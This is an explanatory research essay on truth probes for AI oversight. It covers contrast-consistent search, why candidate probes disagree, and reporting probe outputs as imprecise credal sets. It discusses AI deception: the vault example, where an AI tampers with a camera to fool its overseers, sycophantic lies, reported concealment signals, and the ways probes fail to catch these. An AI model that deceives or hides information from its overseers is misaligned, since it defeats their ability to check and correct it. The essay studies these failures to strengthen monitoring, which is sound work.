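# Imprecise credences from disagreeing truth probes: reporting a range of probabilities in AI oversight

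## What is a truth probe, and what does it mean to believe something to a range of degrees?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, and outputs a probability that a given statement is true. Researchers in AI safety build these probes because people who oversee AI systems increasingly have to judge claims they cannot check themselves. However, several probes can pass every available check and still give the same claim very different probabilities. One way to handle this disagreement is for overseers to report the full range of the probes' outputs. This proposal draws on imprecise probability, a branch of statistics and philosophy that represents a state of belief as a set of probabilities. The two literatures have developed separately, and nobody seems to have published a study that combines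 them in exactly this way.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a standard illustration of the oversight problem. An AI runs a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and humans approve the sequences whose predicted footage looks good. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. But the AI could hardly predict doctored footage correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation, so one might train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions from that internal information. Humans can supply correct answers only for the cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates the AI's information faithfully gives the same answers as one that works out what a human viewer would conclude,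 and the two differ only in cases that nobody can label.

Experiments on real models have since found information inside them that does not reach their answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions to verify, half of them valid, and the model output YES every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid item ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, an overseer with access to the model's output scores could have got most of the benefit without a probe. The difference between the scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, and shifting a single threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

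The gap between a model's internal signals and its answers also appears where more is at stake. In the medical cases of *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a linear classifier on a model's activations distinguished hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards. Subtracting these figures gives no clean measure of the gap, because the first measures ranking and the second counts detections. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether eight models can report an experimenter's interference with their own computation. None distinguished real interference from a sham by more than a negligible margin, although a linear probe found the information in the internal state. In April 2026, according to TechRadar, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described internal signals linked to concealment in their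 model Claude Mythos Preview. These signals did not always appear in its responses.

### How a probe reads activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Probes usually take as input the list at the last token of a statement, because that list can contain information from the whole statement.

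Most truth probes are linear. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write the standard form as

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for the statement, $\mu$ is the average list over the training statements, and $w$ is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe subtracts $\mu$ from $h$, multiplies each resulting number by its weight, and adds up the results. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then converts this sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 1.1 gives about 0.75, and a sum of −1.1 gives about 0.25. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call the truth direction, and the sum measures how far along it a statement lies.

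Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study what the successive layers of image classifiers contribute. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to truthfulness by training classifiers on language-model activations for true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these classifiers fail even on negation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) retraces this history. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes for plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on that kind of sentence from layer 4 on. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones, and the problem went away only in the middle layers.

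All of these truth probes are supervised, meaning they learn from statements paired with the right answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. All were linear, and they differed most in the composition of their training data. But overseers have trusted labels, meaning true/false answers they can verify themselves, for only a few statements, and these are unlikely to include the claims they most want to check. A supervised probe can therefore go wrong in the same way as the reporter in the vault.

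### Contrast-consistent search

Label-free probes are trained on statements that aren't marked as true or false. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Its premise is that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a text share. In particular, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

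The method starts from contrast pairs. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?" the researcher writes one text that ends in "Yes", $x^+$, and one that ends in "No", $x^-$, and records the model's activations for both. The two texts differ in two respects: one is true and the other false, but they also end in different words, and a probe could easily latch on to the words. So CCS normalises. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts, which removes what the ending contributes on average. A linear probe with a sigmoid, as above, then maps each text to a probability, and training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average over all pairs:

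$$L = \underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3. To be consistent with the 0.3, the "Yes" output would have to be 0.7, so the consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. The confidence term is the square of the smaller output, 0.3² = 0.09. The loss for the pair is the sum of the two terms, 0.10.

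| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that output 0.5 for every text would score perfectly without the confidence term, as would one that output 0 for every text without the consistency term. CCS answers the question by averaging its two estimates of the probability of "Yes", 0.8 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which gives 0.75.

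This procedure doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Reversing the sign of every weight changes the outputs from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.7, and the final answer from 0.75 to 0.25. The original loss treats the two versions slightly differently, but *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) uses a symmetric confidence term that gives both a loss of 0.05. Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring whichever orientation was more accurate. They also sketched a way to choose the orientation without labels: if the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, the statement "both are true" must be false, so the group it falls in is the false one. A few trusted labels would also work. A harder problem is that many features other than truth can satisfy the loss.

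On models from 2022, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a supervised probe. It is a proof of concept, and later work has complicated the explanation of why it works. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets. It reached 99% accuracy on statements about cities in nearly every run, but averaged 71% on one dataset of logical inferences, with a standard deviation of 14 points. They also found that the confidence term, besides ruling out a constant answer of 0.5, pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. With the consistency term alone, accuracy on the cities dataset fell to 70%, and it was 67% when they blocked the constant solution another way.

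In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) treat the probe's outputs as a model's degrees of belief, the consistency term of the loss as a measure of incoherence, and the confidence term as a measure of indecision. They also propose training several probes at once, on different layers, and suggest that each may pick up one of several internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. Their method then looks for the single coherent set of probabilities closest to all the outputs. Whether the result should be a single set of probabilities depends on what a degree of belief is.

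### From one credence to a set of them

Suppose an AI that maintains a company's software submits a change and claims that it leaves the access controls intact. The overseers don't have time to verify this. They have two candidate probes, which are truth probes that have passed the available checks but may not track the truth. One gives the claim a probability of 0.25 and the other 0.75.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. On the orthodox view, a rational person's credences fit together in one probability function. It assigns each statement a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for certainties, and the numbers of statements that exclude each other add up. For a yes/no statement $X$ this means $p(\text{not } X) = 1 - p(X)$. Credences guide action through expected utility, the value of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Say that approving the change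 is worth 10 if the claim is true and −20 if it is false, while blocking it is worth 0 either way. The expected utility of approving is then

$$10\,p(X) - 20\,(1 - p(X)) = 30\,p(X) - 20$$

An overseer who used the second probe's 0.75 as their credence would get 2.5 and approve, but one who used the first probe's 0.25 would get −12.5 and should block.

The alternative is to represent the state of belief by a credal set, which is a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each function represents one member's opinion. The classic case for such sets is Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of red is 1/3, but the probability of blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than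 on blue, and also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability function makes both choices best, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set can at least record the difference between a known chance and an unknown one.

To get from a few probes to a credal set, one usually takes the convex hull: the given probability functions together with all their weighted averages. For the software claim this yields every value $0.25\lambda + 0.75(1 - \lambda)$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which is the whole interval from 0.25 to 0.75. The smallest and largest values in the set are the lower and upper probability of the claim. A weighted average can never fall outside the numbers it averages, so the extremes always belong to the original probes. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*,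 state the rule for any finite number $M$ of predictors:

$$\underline{P}(X) = \min_{m \le M} p_m(X), \qquad \overline{P}(X) = \max_{m \le M} p_m(X)$$

The range for the negation follows from $\overline{P}(X) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } X)$. If two probes gave a claim 0.6 and 0.9, its range would be 0.6 to 0.9 and the range for its negation would be 0.1 to 0.4. In the software case, both ranges happen to be 0.25 to 0.75.

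An interval report gives only the lower and upper probability of a statement. For a single yes/no claim, this loses no information, because the interval is the convex set of probabilities. With several statements, it can lose a lot. In Ellsberg's urn, the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but every member of the credal set gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3, and nobody could work that out from the two intervals alone.

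The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces the history of belief without exact numbers. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good wrote of a "black box" that yields only comparative judgements, and many read him as holding that the box contains a precise probability we cannot access. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who introduced the term "credal set", thought the imprecision could be real: on thin evidence, even a person with perfect insight into their own mind may not be justified in settling on one number. Levi also wanted the sets to be convex, because he thought someone torn between two probability functions should not rule out any weighted average of them as a way to resolve the conflict. Peter Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise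 Probabilities*, developed a full statistical theory of the subject and popularised its name. The difference between Levi's view and the one ascribed to Good also applies to probes. A range of 0.25 to 0.75 might mean that one of the two numbers is right and the overseers cannot tell which, or that their evidence supports nothing more precise.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a credal set built without truth probes, from several small trained add-ons to one frozen language model. The system commits to an answer only if no member of the set could favour a different answer.

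Overseers whose two probes give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 have five broad options. They can pick one probe, perhaps the one with the better record on the trusted labels, and ignore the other. They can average the two, which gives 0.5 and an expected utility of −5 for approving the change. They can act on the worst case, the expected utility of −12.5 under the first probe, and block the change. They can abstain from giving a verdict and pass the case on, usually to a human reviewer. Or they can report the range from 0.25 to 0.75 and choose by a decision rule designed for sets of probabilities.

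## Why do candidate truth probes disagree, and how far apart are they?

The probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 in the software example are invented. The gap between real probes would depend partly on how many features inside a language model behave like truth. In late 2022 Collin Burns, lead author of the CCS paper, guessed that future models that know more than people do would have very few such features. He presented his guess as a chain of hypotheses.

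Burns expected such a model to consistently represent only a small number of "truth-like" features, which have the kind of logical consistency that CCS looks for. Representing whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so is often useful for predicting text, but representing whether one particular celebrity would think so rarely is, unless the text is about that person. Researchers could therefore list all the truth-like features by running CCS once, running it again for a feature uncorrelated with the first, and so on. One of these features would be the model's own belief, and a few bits of information would be enough to identify it. Each bit answers one yes/no question, so $n$ bits can single out one of $2^n$ candidates. Burns usually imagined needing 1 to 3 bits, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even 10 bits (1,024 candidates) would make little difference.

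The main rival on his list was "what a human would say". Representing this helps a model predict human text, and Burns suspected that the models of the time represented little else. Trusted labels can't separate it from the model's own belief, for the same reason that they can't separate the two reporters in the vault example. Burns suggested looking at questions beyond human knowledge, where the human feature should stay near 50/50 and the model's belief should be confidently true or false. If one candidate probe gave the software claim 0.5 and another gave it 0.95, this test would favour the second. But the test fails where people are confidently wrong, because the feature that represents their opinion is then confident too. Burns also mentioned "what a misaligned AI system would say" as a possible third candidate, and thought it could be harder to rule out.

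### Twenty directions

In early 2023 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger tested whether CCS finds a unique direction, using the question-answering model UnifiedQA and the open language model GPT-J. He trained an ordinary CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the first, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on up to 20 probes. Nora Belrose had suggested this procedure, which is called recursive CCS. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, a probe that couldn't use the first direction still reached 91%, compared with 92% for the first probe.

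Roger concluded that there were at least 20 good candidates for the model's "beliefs", and that choosing among them would take at least 20 bits. Picking one item from a list of 20 takes only about 4.3 bits, but he had found that combinations of the 20 directions often made good probes too. If each direction can be either in or out of the combination, there are $2^{20}$ possibilities (more than a million), and picking one takes 20 bits.

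Roger was counting directions, however, while Burns was counting features. Roger gave a simple example of the difference. Suppose the activations of every true statement sit at (1, 1, …, 1) and those of every false statement at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate axis separates true from false perfectly, and the axes are all orthogonal, but probes along them give identical answers on every statement. Twenty such probes would therefore produce no range. They would disagree only on a statement whose activations broke the pattern, say at (1, −1, 1, …), as a claim unlike anything in the training data might. So Roger's result shows that CCS doesn't find a unique direction, but it doesn't show that the model contains 20 different features.

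His other measurements show that a candidate probe can pass an accuracy check and still output poor probabilities. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every input has a CCS loss of 0.20. Some trained probes had a higher loss than this on held-out data because they had overfitted and often gave high probabilities to both "Yes" and "No". Their accuracy stayed high because averaging the two outputs hid many of these errors. Even probes with random weights scored well above 50% accuracy, partly because the scoring method uses the labels to choose the better orientation.

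### What the CCS loss cannot rule out

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, went further and proved that the CCS loss has no special connection to truth. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns each question $q$ either 0 or 1. It could be "the correct answer is yes", but it could equally be "the question has an even number of letters". Now define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$, and substitute it into the loss:

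$$L = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = [h - h]^2 + 0 = 0$$

The second term vanishes because $h$ is 0 or 1, so the smaller of $h$ and $1 - h$ is always 0. A loss of 0 is the best possible. The probe's final answer is the average of its two estimates, $\tfrac{1}{2}\big[h + (1 - (1 - h))\big] = h$. The probe that counts letters therefore gets a perfect score, just like the probe that knows the answers. (A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach this.)

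Their second theorem takes any existing probe and any list of desired yes/no answers. It keeps the outputs where the probe's verdict matches the list and replaces both outputs with 1 minus their value where it doesn't. The new probe gives exactly the listed answers and, if the confidence term is symmetric, has the same loss as the old one. Reversing the sign of every weight flips all questions at once, but this construction can flip each one separately. If a low loss were the only check, the candidates could therefore disagree completely about any claim.

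Both theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can't express most of these rules, and training might never find the ones it can express. In practice, the result depends on which features stand out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They used CCS to try to detect whether film reviews from the IMDb dataset were positive or negative, training 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

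One experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews, which had been high, fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes now separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two simpler methods that ignore consistency also picked up the added words: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and a clustering method. A supervised probe could still classify the reviews, so the information needed to do so was still present but no longer the most prominent.

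In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, "an expert at classifying the sentiment of movie reviews", and included her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This doesn't prove that they had found a representation of her beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe that only detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt would get the same results.

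The most relevant experiment for candidate probes is the third, in which Alice sorts short texts by topic. The prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. The CCS probes did well on other topics, but on companies almost half of them gave Alice's answer and the rest gave the right one. The probes differed only in their starting weights. Overseers with trusted labels only for animals, films and albums would have accepted both groups of probes.

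Farquhar and colleagues also replied to Burns that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and that each set of beliefs has much the same logical structure as knowledge. They expected new consistency conditions to have the same problem. These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. An instruction-tuned model was harder to distract, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times, but the theorems don't depend on the model.

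### Probes from different domains

More recent studies mostly train supervised probes on one kind of statement and test them on another. They usually measure performance with AUROC, the fraction of true–false pairs in which the true statement scores higher. If a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher.

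Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and their main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred well between the general-knowledge sets, but there was little transfer between biology or mathematics and the other sets. Most pairs of probes had directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are orthogonal). When the researchers forced the probes to rely on as few activations as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of these activations.

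Such cosines are easy to over-interpret. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0. Roger, comparing CCS probes trained from different starting points, regarded 0.4 as quite large, whereas Azizian and colleagues describe values below 0.5 as near-orthogonal. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed each task's direction as the average difference between correct and incorrect answers, using 50 questions per task. Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, no two tasks had directions with a cosine above 0.31. However, in the smallest Qwen model, the direction for science questions raised accuracy on biology questions by 20 percentage points over the model's own answer probabilities, even though the two tasks' directions had a cosine below 0.16. The same science direction lowered accuracy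 by 11 points on a test of plausible sentence endings.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, have an explanation. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most others. In their data, the 8,192 activations of Llama-3.3-70B had fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Two probes can differ in thousands of weights that almost never affect their outputs, and the ordinary cosine counts all of these differences. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations on the test statements:

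$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' pre-sigmoid sums across the test statements. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe transferred well to the other four kinds, but on sycophantic lies the probes' AUROC was about 0.55, hardly better than guessing. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie when the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's.

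The probes did equally badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements rather than false ones broke the user's expectations. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth datasets, meaning it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

Part of the problem with sycophancy seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, the kind of model overseers mostly deal with. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the raw version of Llama-3.3-70B's family, but only 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

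### Does training on everything help?

The two papers seem to contradict each other on whether training on a mixture of tasks solves the problem. Azizian and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. Ying and colleagues report that a probe trained on all their domains together does well on all of them, including sycophantic lying, and take this as evidence that general truth directions exist.

However, the two groups ran different tests. The failure Azizian and colleagues stress came from probes trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh. When they included the seventh task in the training data, the probe fell only slightly short of one trained on that task alone. Ying and colleagues trained on examples from every domain, and they too conclude that reliably detecting sycophantic lying requires training on it. Both sets of results show that one probe can cover many domains as long as each is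 in the training data.

Researchers still disagree about what a probe measures when it works in several subjects. Suppose correct and incorrect answers differ along one axis in mathematics and along an unrelated axis in biology. A probe with weights on both axes works in both subjects, but it is useless in a third subject with a different axis. Azizian and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Adding up the weights of seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. A system of 16 nonlinear probes, with a component that chose among them, did no better on a left-out task than a single linear probe.

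Ying and colleagues allow that their general directions may be composites of this kind. When they pushed the smaller Llama model's activations along a general direction, its preference for correct answers got slightly worse, while most domain-specific directions improved it slightly. But their successful transfer between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics is hard to explain if the axes are completely separate. The studies also differ in ways that could matter. Azizian and colleagues probed the last layer of small models after the models had answered a question, while Ying and colleagues probed a middle layer of a much larger model, mostly on ready-made statements.

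The test with a left-out task matters more for oversight, because overseers most need help with claims they can't label. Probes have had some success even there. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes only on simple factual statements and applied them to exam and trivia questions in Llama-3.1-8B. On the exam questions, these probes generally did better than ones trained on exam questions. On trivia, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct, compared with 64% of those that a probe rated as probably true. But Bao and colleagues warn that their probes probably pick up a mixture of fact and widely accepted human belief. Burns's rival feature would pass all of these tests, because people wrote the answer keys.

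### Layers, instructions and the word "not"

Two probes for the same statements in the same model can also disagree because they read different layers. Poulis and colleagues found that their early-layer probes got negated sentences backwards, and traced the problem to a direction that tracks truth in plain sentences but flips sign in sentences with "not". At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a general direction that works for both kinds of sentence. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated.

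Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they probed the 8-billion-parameter model at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions still level, so some of the failures may reflect the choice of layer.

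The truth direction a probe finds also depends on the instructions in the prompt. Poulis and colleagues presented the same statements either on their own or after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost orthogonal. The exact wording of the question mattered much less. Adding the question also helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to simple facts, but it didn't help with counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists.

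The wording of the statements partly explains why some probes succeed or fail. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers that use only the words, without access to the model. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one number is smaller. Accuracy was 7% in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% in one with 70 billion. The words-only classifier scored 0%, so the smaller model's probe failed in almost the same way as a classifier that used only wording. Wording doesn't explain everything, though, because probes trained on both kinds of comparison reached 97% on Spanish–English translations, where the words-only classifier scored 49%.

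### Noise, domains and features

These cases involve three causes of disagreement, and they call for different remedies.

Training noise is variation from random starting weights and the choice of training examples. Farquhar and colleagues found that the accuracy of CCS on Chinchilla varied more between random starts than that of PCA or clustering. Random starts affect the usual supervised probes less, because logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given training set. Their noise comes mainly from having few labels. More data and averaging over repeated runs both reduce it.

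Probes can also disagree because they were trained on different domains and each works only in its own. A mathematics probe and a biology probe may both be excellent in their own domains but give unrelated answers about a software change. Averaging their answers doesn't help much, since there is no particular reason to trust either one on software. Labels for software changes would help, but overseers have few.

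The hardest disagreements to resolve are between probes that track different features. In the experiment with companies, one group of probes tracked the true topic and the other tracked Alice's answers. Both features are real, and more texts about animals and films would only make each group more confident. Resolving the disagreement requires a case where the two features differ and somebody knows the correct answer.

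In practice the causes overlap. The early-layer probes failed on negated sentences because they were tracking the wrong feature, although the failure looks like a problem of domain. In the experiment with companies, random starting weights decided which feature a probe tracked, so an average over many runs would have blended the truth with Alice's answers. Overseers could look for this by retraining each probe many times and plotting the results for a single claim. Two separate clusters would suggest that the probes are tracking two features, while scatter around one value would suggest noise.

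### The spread on a single statement

None of the transfer scores gives the width of a range. AUROC depends only on the order in which a probe ranks statements. Suppose one probe gives two true statements 0.95 and 0.90 and two false ones 0.10 and 0.05, and another gives the same four statements 0.55, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.51. Both have a perfect AUROC of 1, but the range for the third statement runs from 0.10 to 0.52. Doubling all of a probe's weights leaves its AUROC unchanged but turns an output of 0.75 into 0.90. Cosines, including the weighted version, have the same limitation because they ignore the length of the weight vectors.

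The accuracy of two probes on a set of statements only loosely limits how often they disagree. If each classifies 90% of the statements correctly, they might misclassify the same statements and never disagree, or misclassify entirely different ones and disagree on 20% of the set. Their accuracy on this set doesn't limit how often they disagree on other statements.

Several studies come close to measuring the spread. Farquhar and colleagues compared the verdicts of CCS and PCA, but not their probabilities, and found that the two agreed on the same question more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used four kinds of probe and measured how far a probe's probability for a statement moved when they changed the sentence before it. Even irrelevant sentences could shift it. This measures how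 much one probe varies across contexts, not how much several probes differ in the same context. They also rescaled the probes so that their outputs had equal variance, which makes the methods comparable but removes some of the differences that a range would contain.

A narrow spread wouldn't always be reassuring either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe trained on true and false statements confidently assigned one of those labels to statements that are neither. Several probes with this fault could agree closely about a statement that is neither true nor false.

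No published study seems to report, for each statement, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities given by a set of candidate probes. Measuring this gap would require no new method and no labels, only running all the candidates on the same statements and recording both extremes.

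## When do the outputs of several probes form a credal set?

Overseers can always record the highest and lowest probe outputs for a claim, even if the probes are broken. But the resulting range represents a state of belief only if each probe's outputs could come from a probability function and there is some reason to include these probes and leave out others. Known methods largely meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet.

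The construction has five steps:

1. Choose the candidate probes.
2. Calibrate each one, so that about 70% of the statements to which it gives 0.7 are true.
3. Repair incoherence, by adjusting each probe's outputs until they obey the laws of probability.
4. Form the set from the adjusted outputs.
5. Report it, in full or as a lower and upper probability for each statement.

### Calibration

A sigmoid keeps a probe's outputs between 0 and 1, but this doesn't make them probabilities. For example, only 80% of the statements that a probe scores at about 0.95 might be true. Platt scaling, a standard correction, takes the sum $z$ that the probe computes before the sigmoid and replaces the output $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(az + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values that best fit a set of labelled statements. An output of 0.95 corresponds to a $z$ of about 2.94. With $a = 0.47$ and $b = 0$, the corrected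 output is $\sigma(1.38)$, or about 0.80.

Raw probe outputs can be poorly calibrated. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on answers to medical questions in 16 combinations of language model and linguistic register (style of wording). It measured the expected calibration error, which groups statements by the probability they receive, compares the average probability in each group with the share of true statements, and averages the gaps. The mean error was 0.341 for raw outputs and 0.135 after Platt scaling. Only one of the 16 combinations had an error as low as 0.05, the conventional threshold for good calibration. A more flexible correction did worse than Platt scaling, with a mean error of 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small sample.

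Calibration also removes much of the disagreement that arises only because one probe has larger weights than another. A range built from raw outputs partly measures these differences in scale.

However, calibration needs labels, and overseers have trusted labels mainly for easy claims. A correction that works on easy claims may fail on harder ones. For one model in the medical study, the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register, even though the subject was always medicine.

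### Coherence

A probe's outputs are coherent if a single probability function could have produced all of them. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that this is a different requirement from calibration. Calibration concerns averages over many cases, so a well-calibrated system can still give one claim 0.7 and its negation 0.6. Someone who treated these numbers as fair prices would pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the claim is true and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it is false, losing 0.30 either way.

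CCS enforces very little coherence. Its loss penalizes inconsistency only between the "Yes" and "No" answers to the same question, and training can accept some inconsistency in exchange for more confidence. The loss has no term linking "Cats are mammals" to the separate sentence "Cats are not mammals", and none for conjunctions or conditional probabilities. Burns and colleagues left both calibration and further consistency constraints to future work. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) state in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* that CCS scores aren't probabilities in the classical sense and may not add up to 1 across contradictory wordings. Ordinary supervised probes lack even the penalty on inconsistent "Yes" and "No" answers, because they learn from each statement separately.

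A probe's outputs for different statements should be coherent even though each statement is a separate input, because the statements describe the same world. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about prompts, noting that a person who answers "Will it rain?" in one conversation and "Will it rain and be cold?" in another still shouldn't give the second a higher probability. It also notes that incoherence may be in the underlying beliefs or may come from the method of measuring them. Incoherent probe outputs could therefore come from the language model or from the probe.

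Both explanations are plausible. Li and colleagues tested two systems on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open language model. They asked each system whether a given label was correct and, separately, whether it was not. Over 480 such pairs, the sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen, the average difference was 0.293 when the probabilities were taken from its next-token scores and 0.122 when it wrote them out. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. With the token scores, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. These results come from the models' answers, not from probes, but a probe that accurately read incoherent beliefs would also give incoherent probabilities.

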